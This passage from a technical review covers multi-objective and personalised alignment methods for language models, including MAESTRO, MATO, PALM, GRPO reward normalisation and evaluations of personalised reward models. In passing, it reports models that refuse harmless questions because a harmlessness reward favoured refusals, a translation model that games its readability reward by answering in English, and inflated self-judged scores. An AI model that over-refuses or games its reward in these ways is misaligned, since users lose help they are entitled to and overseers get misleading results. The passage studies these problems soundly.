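| Rewarded soups | Average the experts' parameters | One per objective | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Average the experts' parameters | One per objective | At least 18.78 |
| Multi-objective decoding | Mix the experts' predictions | One per objective | – |
| Rewards-in-Context | Write target scores into the prompt | One | 20.12 |
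| Panacea | Set the weights inside the network | One | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Write percentages into the prompt | One | 8.95 |
| MATO | Rebalance predictions at each token | One | 0 |
| PALM | Pick the best of a small set | Three to six in tests | – |

Except for MATO's, which is zero, the training times come from Lee, Cho and Park's test on harmlessness and helpfulness. These times vary a lot with the set-up. For example, Luo and colleagues trained Rewards-in-Context in 3.4 hours.

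### Rebalancing the weights mid-answer

The simplest option is to tell an ordinary chatbot what the user wants, and this works fairly well. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions that were each paired with four preferences. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. The share of answers scoring at least 3 on all four rose from 43% when the model couldn't see the preferences to 70% when they were in the prompt.

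Prompting was less effective at setting priorities. When the researchers shifted the stated weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, the answers' scores didn't spread out evenly between the two.

For each token, MATO runs the same model once without any preferences in the prompt, once with all of them, and once with each on its own. A token scores well on a preference if stating that preference makes the model more likely to write it. MATO adds up these scores over the answer so far and moves weight to the preferences that are falling behind:

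new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−score so far / τ)

The constant τ, which Luo and colleagues set to 1, controls how closely the weights stay to the user's. Suppose a user weights expertise and accessibility equally, and the partly written answer has scored 2 on expertise and 1 on accessibility. For the next token, the weights become 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility. MATO then mixes the predictions much as multi-objective decoding does, but uses the separately prompted runs in place of trained experts, and amplifies the result in 80 small steps.

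The gain over simpler methods was small. With Qwen3-8B, MATO scored at least 3 on all four preferences in 75% of answers, compared with 74% for OPAD, the best of the other methods that need no training. The lowest of the four scores averaged 3.42, against 3.39 for OPAD and 3.23 for prompting alone. MATO was also slower, taking 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a model trained in advance. A 300-token answer would therefore take 48 seconds instead of 15. Running the prompts in parallel saves a little time.

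The rebalancing can work against the user. If someone gives expertise a weight of 0.8 and accessibility 0.2, and the expertise score is 3 points ahead, the formula cuts the weight on expertise to 0.17, even though this user wanted expertise to be ahead. The test with four preferences weighted them all equally, so it couldn't reveal this problem. The test with helpfulness and humour did vary the weights, and MATO followed them better than the other training-free methods.

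### A small set of policies

A portfolio works because one policy is often close to the best for many weightings. It is hard to choose the policies without first making one for every weighting. PALM starts from a grid of weight vectors that is finer where a weight is small. In an evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest point to (0.95, 0.05) can be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight.

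PALM then makes a policy for one grid point at a time, skipping any point that the existing policies already cover. To decide which points to skip, it needs an upper limit on how well a new policy could score. Suppose the best possible score is 10 when all the weight is on helpfulness and 6 when it is all on harmlessness. At an even split, any policy's score is the average of its scores at those two extremes, so no policy can score more than 8. If an existing policy scores 7.8 there, a new one could gain at most 0.2. When the search ends, PALM removes redundant policies.

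Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio needs at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where d is the number of objectives and smaller values of μ and α mean tighter tolerances. This limit is very loose. With two objectives, μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, it allows about 1,100 policies, and with four it allows hundreds of millions. In practice far fewer were enough. In a test with four objectives, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. Those five also did only moderately worse on weightings of all 19 scores available in that dataset, probably because many of the scores rise and fall together.

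Evenly spaced weights can fill a portfolio with models that behave almost the same. Kim and colleagues asked three models "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" The model with a 50–50 weighting gave almost the same answer as one with all the weight on a single objective. The weighting PALM selected, about 70–30, gave an answer unlike either extreme. For a given portfolio size, PALM generally came closer to the best achievable scores than evenly spaced weights did, though it had to make more policies during its search.

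A provider can test five policies more thoroughly than an endless range, and users who can't express their preferences as numbers can choose between sample answers. But a policy with a nearly optimal weighted sum may not be what a user wanted. If a user weights two objectives equally, answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same weighted sum, so PALM could drop either one as redundant for that user.

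### MAESTRO: choosing which weightings to train on

MAESTRO puts a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of the prompt, followed by a short description of each objective. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on the sum of the objectives' rewards, weighted by those percentages. In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With an even split, it adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses.

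Training requires a supply of weightings. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every split equally likely, (5, 5) makes even splits more likely, and (0.5, 0.5) makes extreme splits more likely. Lee, Cho and Park tried all three. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked best. For humour and helpfulness, it worked worst, leaving the model with a narrow range of behaviour, and none of the three covered the difficult trade-offs well.

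They attribute this to maximising an average. Suppose 10% of the weightings in training are hard to serve. One policy scores 1.1 on the easy weightings and 0.4 on the hard ones, while another scores 1.0 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.03 against 0.95, so training favours it, even though it is worse for users with the hard weightings. Nobody knows before training which weightings will be hard, and these may change as the model improves.

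MAESTRO therefore adds an adversary, a small program that adjusts the Dirichlet parameters during training. It starts from (1, 1). In each round it draws eight weightings, and the model answers a question under each. The program scores every answer on each objective by comparing it with the other seven, then takes the weighted sum. If the answers did poorly when an objective had a high weight, the adversary raises that objective's parameter, so that training includes more weightings that favour it. If even splits did worst, it raises both parameters. The update for objective i is

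αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ)

where gᵢ is the estimated effect on the model's score of raising αᵢ slightly, and η is a step size, 0.1 for two objectives. If gᵢ is −0.5, the parameter grows by about 5%. The model then trains on 64 questions with weightings from the updated distribution, and the next round begins.

The adversary's distribution over weightings changes more gradually as the model improves than a choice of the single worst weighting, which would jump around. It also covers neighbouring weightings. But with two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can't concentrate on two separate splits in the middle, only around one split or towards both extremes.

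A low score is also an imperfect sign that a weighting needs more training. If the only possible answers scored (1, 0) and (0, 1), even a perfect model would get a weighted sum of 1 at the extremes and only 0.5 at an even split. The adversary would keep directing training to even splits, although the model could not improve there. Subtracting each weighting's best achievable score would fix this, but finding those scores would require training a model for each weighting. Lee, Cho and Park describe their update as a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

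The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness, averaged over five training runs. Each method was tested under eleven weightings, and the columns show the average and lowest weighted sums.

| Method | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 0.760 |

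MAESTRO also matched or beat the separate models trained for each weighting. It took 8.95 GPU hours to train, and one of those models took about 9.3, so in this test accepting any weighting required no more compute than training for a single one. What it learned about reading percentages also carried over to objectives outside its training. When Lee, Cho and Park trained a model on one pair of objectives and named the other pair in the prompt, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's under the same prompts.

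MAESTRO did less well on summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original text. Its average score ranked third among the five methods, and its lowest score ranked fourth. The two reward models ranked summaries almost independently, so there was little conflict for the adversary to find.

All of these scores come from reward models, mostly the same ones that the methods trained on. In a check with different reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The check also showed that, on one dataset, the models from every method refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. This happened because the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals. The tests used Llama 2, a model from 2023, with answers of at most 128 tokens.

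### When a stated weight has little effect

A user who asks for two objectives to be weighted 50/50 may get answers closer to 90/10. Many language models now learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals, a measure of their spread. The result is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

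Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, when the rewards are independent, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose two rewards have equal weights, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. The total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. The correlation with the advantage is 0.0995 for the first reward and 0.995 for the second, so the first has almost no effect on training. To give them equal influence, the user would have to ask for about 91% of the first and 9% of the second.

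In one of Ichihara and colleagues' tests, a model had to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and another measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. Trained with GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in some cases it stopped using Japanese. One reply in English scored 0.99 for readability. Overall, an AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

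The remedy was to subtract each reward's average and divide by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. The judge preferred the resulting model's translations 68.8% of the time.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, for a further reason. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns both points, so the second point makes no difference. Normalising the rewards separately doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

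However, normalising each reward separately can exaggerate trivial differences. If two answers have safety scores of 0.90 and 0.91, dividing by their standard deviation gives them the same advantages as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by measuring each reward's average and spread once, before reinforcement learning begins, and using those figures throughout.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of one reward largely determining the size of each update. In its example, one reward contributes 91.1% of the quantity GRPO divides by. The method removes the effect of scale from the divisor but leaves the total reward unchanged, so a reward with a large spread would still dominate the choice between answers. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by shifting weight away from objectives the model already does well on. This may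 speed up learning, but the model is then no longer trained with the weights the user stated.

Whether a program should normalise the scores depends on where the weights came from. A person who types "50%" doesn't know how much the reward models' scores vary, so putting the scores on a common scale is a reasonable way to interpret the request. But weights inferred from comparisons are already fitted to the scale of the scores used to infer them. If the Bradley–Terry model assigns someone equal weights on scores with spreads of 1 and 10, that person's choices depended mostly on the second score. Normalising the scores without adjusting the weights would discard that information.

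Even when objectives are on a common scale, changing a weight may have little effect if one objective is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The model learned to stay under the limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, though it initially got fewer answers right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard maths test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

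They had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then relaxed the limit steadily, as a user would expect.

A weighted sum can also worsen one objective when a different step would improve both. Suppose a model has two parameters, and helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and harmlessness in the direction (−0.5, 0.5). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined step is (0.7, 0.1), which makes the model less harmless. A step of (0.3, 0.7) would improve both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that turns the step towards directions that improve both objectives.

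Without a limit, the correction can overshoot and favour an objective the user cares little about, so Chen and colleagues cap each objective's share of it at the user's weight. If the correction would give two objectives shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and the user's weight for the second is 0.2, the cap reduces the 0.9 to 0.2. They prove that training still settles only where no small step improves the weighted sum. The correction therefore improves how training reaches a trade-off, but the limits of weighted sums still apply.

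### Outcomes that no weighting selects

Suppose a chatbot can produce three answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No other answer dominates the balanced one, but like the robot's compromise route C, it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Its sum is always 0.4, while one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe such outcomes as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

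A floor solves the problem by ruling out any answer that scores too low on an objective. If both scores must be at least 0.3, only (0.4, 0.4) qualifies. When several answers qualify, the weighted sum can choose among them. The floor has to apply to each answer, not to the average. Otherwise, a model that gave each extreme answer half the time would pass with an average of (0.5, 0.5), even though half of its answers scored 0 on harmlessness.

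A floor requires scores that mean the same thing for every answer, so designers can't set one on scores that only compare an answer with others in its group. A safety floor of 0.3 also rejects an answer that scores 0.299, however helpful it is. If no answer passes, the designers need a fallback.

A priority ordering, like the contextual one for robots, would choose (1, 0) if helpfulness came first, so it doesn't help a user who wants balance. When scores come in steps, a lopsided weighting can have the same effect as a priority ordering. If both scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.91 and 0.09 are enough, because one step on the first objective adds 0.091 to the weighted sum and the second objective can add at most 0.09.

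Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a priority ordering over continuous scores. Each value of the first score would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the values of the second, and the first score has too many values for the stretches to fit without overlapping. Liu and colleagues' rule that only correct answers earn the length reward is a practical compromise. It puts correctness first but uses a threshold, so a single number is enough.

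A concave utility gives each further gain in an objective less value than the one before. If the chatbot adds up the square roots of the scores, each extreme answer is worth 1 and the balanced one is worth 2 × √0.4, or about 1.26. The user's weights can still multiply the square roots, in which case the balanced answer wins when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.37 and 0.63, and one of the extremes wins otherwise.

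The designers must also decide whether to take the square roots before or after averaging. If the program averages the scores first, the fifty-fifty mixture of extremes is worth 2 × √0.5, about 1.41, and beats the balanced answer. If it takes the square roots first, the mixture is worth only 1. Taking the square roots first suits a user who has to use each answer, while averaging first suits one who only cares about the total over many answers.

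### Whether a single number is enough

These limits are part of a wider dispute about reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a reward is enough to explain intelligence and its related abilities. For example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception to recognise dirty utensils, motor control to handle them and social skills to get children to make less mess. They acknowledge that an agent may have several goals, but write that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They regard maximising a scalar as the general solution, with multi-objective methods solving a special case.

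Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They argue that a linear combination can miss the best compromise, as it does with (0.4, 0.4), and that people and animals have drives such as hunger, thirst and social contact, with no single primary objective above them. They also argue that an agent that receives only the total has to start learning again when its user's priorities change. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

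Silver and colleagues' position also covers nonlinear rewards, since a designer could build a floor or a square root into the reward and still give the agent one number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley answer in a 2022 Alignment Forum post that this makes learning harder. Suppose a robot must keep its total safety score above a floor. The score may rise above the floor early in a run and fall below it later, so nobody can calculate the reward until the run ends. Until then, the robot gets zero reward at every step and little indication of which action mattered.

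This objection is much weaker for a chatbot that gives a single answer. In MAESTRO, as in most training of this kind, the reward models score only complete answers, so applying a floor or a square root to the scores would cause no delay. The objection would be strong again for an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

The argument about changing priorities is harder to answer. A single number may be enough for one user with known, fixed weights, but to serve users with different weights, the program must recalculate that number for each of them, which requires keeping the scores separate. At each step, MAESTRO combines separate scores into one total using a new weighting, and the model learns from that total. None of this settles Silver and colleagues' larger claim about how intelligence arises, which doesn't depend on whether one policy can serve many users.

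Most of the systems in the first table let a user give two objectives equal weight but not require a score of at least 0.3 on each. Rewards-in-Context comes closest to allowing such minimums, because its prompt contains target scores instead of weights. A user could ask it for scores of (0.4, 0.4), provided the training data included answers with similar scores.

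## Whether personalised rewards produce the behaviour users want

Predicting which of two answers a user will choose is a step towards writing answers the user likes, but most research on personalised rewards tests only the prediction. Cai and colleagues test their model this way, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does the same with constructed or simulated users. Researchers who have also evaluated the generated answers have found that predicting users' choices well often doesn't lead to answers they like.

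### From ranking answers to writing them

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses three measurements. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the user's chosen answer above the rejected one. Policy accuracy applies the same test to the scoring rule the chatbot uses as it writes. Behavioural alignment compares the text the system generates with text the user wrote.

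Rezk and colleagues regard training a separate chatbot for every user as too expensive, so they steer a shared one with reward-guided decoding. At each step, the program considers the chatbot's likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ × reward(token)

where π is the chatbot's probability for the token, the reward comes from the user's reward model, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts.

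This rule can fail even when the reward model is right. Suppose the chatbot gives the user's chosen answer a total log-probability of −12 and the rejected answer −9, while the reward model correctly gives them 2 points and 1 point. With λ = 1, the combined scores are −10 and −8, so the rejected answer ranks higher. Raising λ to 4 changes the scores to −4 and −5, which corrects the order, but a large λ can also favour clumsy text that the reward model scores highly. The reward model also has to score half-finished sentences, although most reward models learn only from complete answers.

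Policy accuracy still covers only existing answers, and a chatbot could rank two of them correctly but then write one the user dislikes. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. Each preference pairs the researcher's title with the title of a similar paper. In the final test, the system writes a title from an abstract and is scored using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one.

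### How little the accuracy score predicts

Rezk and colleagues first compared the two accuracy measures on existing data. On summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe, which learns base functions and weights, had a reward-model accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. PReF's reward model was right 65% of the time, but the chatbots it guided ranked only 47% to 50% of pairs correctly. Without guidance, the same chatbots ranked 62% to 65% correctly.

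On real choices from PRISM, the pooled reward model was more accurate than every personalised one. The main comparison used only one test choice per user. On the full test set, the pooled model was only slightly more accurate than PReF (64.5% against 62.7%). In the main comparison, VPL's reward model was almost ten percentage points less accurate than the pooled one, but the two led to similar policy accuracy.

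Across both datasets, Kendall's tau between the two measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. So for two methods picked at random, the one with the better reward model would also have the better policy accuracy only about 54% to 66% of the time. These estimates are rough because they cover fewer than a dozen methods, but a developer would need a much stronger relationship to choose between methods by comparing their reward models.

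The table shows results on Pref-LaMP with a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, the largest that Rezk and colleagues tested. GenARM is a pooled reward model designed to score text token by token.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
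| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0 | 66.5 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward and LoRe produce equally good titles, although their reward-model accuracy differs by almost 20 points. This accuracy is a poor test of personalisation, since a model can often reject another paper's title just by comparing it with the abstract. That may be why a pooled model, which has no information about the author, gets 85% right.

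The best method finds the researcher's past preferences that are most relevant to the new abstract and puts them in the prompt. It beat the best reward-guided method by about three points. But with chatbots of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reward guidance did better, and adding past preferences to the prompt barely helped or slightly hurt.

The set-up may partly explain this reversal, because the reward models stayed at 0.5 billion parameters while the chatbots given the examples got larger. The examples also include the researcher's own titles, which is an obvious advantage when the test is to imitate those titles.

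The reward-guided results are also suspiciously similar. The pooled reward, LoRe and a simple method with a separate small network for each user scored within 0.05 points of one another at every chatbot size. Such different reward models would be unlikely to produce equally good titles every time if they strongly influenced the wording. The experiment may therefore show that this kind of guidance had little effect, rather than that the models learned the wrong preferences.

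### A method that marks its own work

Some earlier studies reported much better results because they used the same reward model to guide the writing and to judge it. Text chosen for its high reward will score well under that model whether or not a person would like it. When Rezk and colleagues repeated this procedure with the three-billion-parameter chatbot, GenARM scored its own guided titles above unguided ones in 100% of cases. Yet the guided titles were less similar to those the researchers had written, with a ROUGE-1 score of 43.3 compared with 44.9 for the unguided titles.

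The developers of the personalised methods do not appear to have published a reply, but Rezk and colleagues' appendices describe changes to the methods and data that count in the methods' favour. Rezk and colleagues ran PReF on PRISM's real choices, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had openly used overlapping simulated ones, and modified it to score one answer at a time. They also trained the alternating version of LoRe without the strong existing reward model that it normally starts from. Their results therefore show how adapted versions perform on realistic data, and do not disprove the original results. However, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results because of errors in preparing the dataset.

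Paper titles are also a narrow test of what people want from a chatbot. A title is short, its topic largely determines its words, and a good paraphrase gets a low ROUGE-1 score. A researcher might prefer the system's title to their own. Matching the user's past writing makes sense for a program that drafts emails in the user's name, but someone who asks for medical advice doesn't want it written in their own style.

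### Choosing among finished answers

A system can avoid judging half-finished sentences by writing several complete answers and using the reward model to pick one. Rezk and colleagues ruled this out as too slow. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) studied it on five writing tasks, including headlines, paper titles and product reviews. Given examples of the user's writing, a four-billion-parameter chatbot produced up to 30 candidates for each request.

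With as few as five to ten candidates, an ideal selector, which picks the one closest to the user's real text, beat a chatbot fine-tuned on the user's writing. Ordinary reward models captured little of the possible gain from selection. On paper titles, a model pooled across users did no better than picking at random. On product reviews, separate models for each user did worse than the pooled one.

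Zhang and He explain these results with a formula for the expected quality of the selected answer:

quality ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln N)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the candidates' quality, N is the number of candidates, and c is a constant. ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, and it equals 1 for the ideal selector. A model with a correlation of 0.2 gets about a fifth of the available gain, and one with a negative correlation makes the answers worse. Extra candidates help less and less. Going from five to 30 multiplies the work by six but the gain by only about 1.45.

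An average correlation can hide negative or near-zero correlations for individual requests or users. On paper titles, the pooled model's scores were negatively correlated with quality for 46% of requests, compared with 37% for the per-user models. For those requests, the models tended to prefer worse titles. On product reviews, the per-user models had almost no useful signal for a quarter of users, which Zhang and He define as a correlation below 0.1. The pooled model had no such users. These failures were most common among users whose training examples all had similar quality scores, which led the model to predict nearly the same score for everything.

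To include both failures, Zhang and He replace ρ in the formula with

(1 − α)[(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|]

where α is the share of users without a useful signal and β is the share of requests with a negative correlation. The average correlations on the other requests and on these are ρ₊ and ρ₋. Suppose no users lack a signal, β is 0.46, and the two correlations are 0.3 and −0.3. The result is only 0.024, so the good and bad choices almost cancel out, much as they did for the paper titles.

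The proposed fix is to have each user's reward model predict a variance as well as a score. Training minimises

½ log s² + (y − m)²/(2s²)

where y is the true score, m is the predicted score and s² is the predicted variance. An error of 0.2 pulls on the predicted score with a force of 20 when the variance is 0.01, but only 5 when it is 0.04. The model can therefore learn less from examples it can't predict, while the logarithm stops it from declaring everything unpredictable. Zhang and He add a term that helps it rank the best candidates. Once training is over, only the predicted score matters.

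On average across the five tasks, the share of users without a useful signal fell from 15% to zero, and the share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. The new models captured between 51% and 84% of the ideal selector's gain, depending on the task.

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because word overlap with the user's text was both the training target and the main test. On headlines, the method still achieved about half the available gain when measured by similarity in meaning. For each task, Zhang and He trained a separate model for each of the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories, so the method offers little to a new user.

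*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a small network instead of separate models. The network takes as input the chatbot's internal representations of the request, the user's profile and each candidate response, and learns to predict how closely a candidate matches the user's own text. On nine datasets, the best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the available gain from choosing among 64 candidates, and under 12% on eight of the nine. The small network did better on all nine, with less than 0.4% as many parameters. One of the large reward models did better still when trained on the same examples, so its earlier failure came from its original training rather than a lack of capacity.

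They also used the small network to steer the chatbot word by word. On most tasks, this worked only about as well as choosing among two to four finished answers, and on headlines it did worse than no steering. This result is consistent with the weak effect of guidance in Rezk and colleagues' tests.

As a check, Ma and colleagues scored the selected answers with BLEU, another measure of word overlap, and the small network still came first. But the two measures agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of cases. With this much disagreement, neither can be a precise guide to which answer a user would prefer. The researchers left a study with human judges for future work.

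### Damage to objectives the user never mentioned

A reward model can learn a user's preferences well and still become worse at things the user never mentioned. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. When users disagreed strongly, the methods' results differed by up to 36%. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and the best method, which also learned from other users, improved on it by up to 6%.

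Dong and colleagues looked for side effects by taking a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuning it on one user's choices at a time. They then tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons where one answer is better by general standards, such as a correct solution or a refusal to help with something dangerous.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which any users disagreed | How often each user agreed with the majority | Effect on safety and reasoning |
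|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% | Substantial loss |
| TL;DR | 5 real annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Almost none |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% | Substantial loss |

The losses reached 20%. Dong and colleagues call this a "personalization tax" but don't test what causes it. A likely cause is that training on the users' choices didn't reward the model for preserving safety or reasoning.

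Suppose a reward model scores an answer as 2 × caution + 1 × detail, where caution covers both refusing dangerous requests and hedging harmless ones. When someone makes a dangerous request, a refusal (caution 1, detail 0) gets 2 points and a detailed answer (caution 0, detail 1) gets 1. A user who dislikes hedging then picks blunt answers to questions about cooking and travel, so training lowers the weight on caution to 0.5. The refusal now gets 0.5 points, less than the dangerous answer's 1. None of the user's comparisons involved a dangerous request, so this reversal doesn't increase the training loss.

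Safety is underspecified here. Keeping safety as a separate score with a fixed weight would prevent this reversal. Developers could also mix shared safety comparisons into each user's training data, which would test the explanation. If the losses persisted, that might mean some of the simulated users' preferences directly conflict with safety or reasoning. For example, P-SOUPS includes users who want less informative answers, and learning their preferences could make a reward model worse at recognising careful reasoning.

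Dong and colleagues also showed only that the reward models got worse. They didn't use the models to generate text, and a chatbot with its own safety training might still refuse the dangerous request. The reward models barely got worse on the only dataset from real people, though its annotators mostly agreed with one another and were only judging summaries.

Avoiding personalisation also has a downside. One simulated Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model predicted this user's choices badly. A separate model worked well for this user, while the method with the best average accuracy worked only partly.

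Retrieved examples worked best in Rezk and colleagues' tests but worst in Dong and colleagues', where accuracy was close to guessing. Dong and colleagues asked Llama 2 to predict which of two answers a user would prefer, while Rezk and colleagues asked newer models to write in a researcher's style. The age of the model and the difference in task may both have affected the results. Today's models are more capable than those in either study, so developers should repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

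### A test built from personal requirements

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a user's personal needs from general quality. It uses 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

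The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area and 72.4% in its worst. When the prompt included the user's requirements, its accuracy rose to 97.8–99.1%. The model was evidently much better at checking an answer against known requirements than at judging one without them.

However, the model scored 75.9% without seeing the user's profile, so it could succeed only where the user wanted what most people would want. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the model personalises. Adding raw profiles to the prompt generally made the standard reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the profile into a list of likely requirements restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

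Some of the success may also come from differences in general quality. Human raters using a five-point scale scored the rejected answers far lower than the preferred ones on the personal requirements, at about 1.5 compared with 4.9, but also 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds of answer apart up to 65% of the time.

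Ma and colleagues present the benchmark as a good predictor of how a reward model will affect a chatbot's answers. They used six reward models to select a small chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot, then had another language model check the answers against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and these results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Two earlier benchmarks did worse, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests.

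### Which measurements to trust

Developers often use a language model as a quick judge of personalised text. The judge is much more reliable when it is told what the user wants. Given the user's requirements, the judge in *Personalized RewardBench* agreed with human raters on 97.5% of answer pairs, though the pairs were designed to differ clearly. Zhang and He tested a strong general-purpose model without stated requirements. They gave it a user's past headlines and had it score 30 headlines for a new article. The headline the user had actually written ranked 12.7th on average, compared with 15.5th by chance.

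People also have trouble judging what others prefer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately on how well a response suited someone else. Reward models trained on their ratings correlated at only about 0.3 with human judgements, roughly the same as strong language models such as GPT-5.4. The paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

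The most trustworthy test is therefore to show users finished answers to their own requests without telling them which system wrote each one. Users should compare the personalised answer with one from the same chatbot with retrieved examples in its prompt, since that method takes fewer resources. They should also compare it with an answer personalised for somebody else, a control that Shenfeld and colleagues did not report for PReF. Reliably telling a 60% win rate from chance takes about 200 independent comparisons. That is too many for one person, so developers would have to combine results across users and check separately that unusual users aren't getting worse answers.

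Users can't be expected to notice every loss in safety or reasoning, because someone who asks only for recipes will never see how the system handles a dangerous request. Developers also need to run the same safety and reasoning tests on the text each personalised system writes, or at least on a sample that includes users whose preferences are furthest from the majority's. Reward-model accuracy can help them find faults during development, but they shouldn't use it to choose which system to release, and they shouldn't count a reward model's score for text it helped produce as evidence.

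## What optimisation does to objectives the reward leaves out

The damage from an incomplete reward depends on how strongly a policy is optimised for it. A chatbot optimised only slightly for its reward model will handle an omitted objective about the same as before training, but stronger optimisation may sacrifice much of that objective for small gains on others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this process mathematically and worked out when continued optimisation is certain to leave a person worse off.

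### A feed that scores two objectives out of four

In the model, the reward covers only some of the attributes, or objectives, that a person values. The person's utility, a single number for how good the world is for them, rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for a limited resource, such as time or money, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The system changes the world gradually, raising the reward until it reaches its maximum, or forever if there is no maximum. It cuts the attributes that the reward leaves out because this frees some of the resource for the ones the reward covers.

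The recommender system in the example is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not for diversity of content or community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four scores. The squares of the scores can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The starting scores below and the floor of zero are illustrative. The system raises the two rewarded scores equally and lowers the other two equally.

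| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
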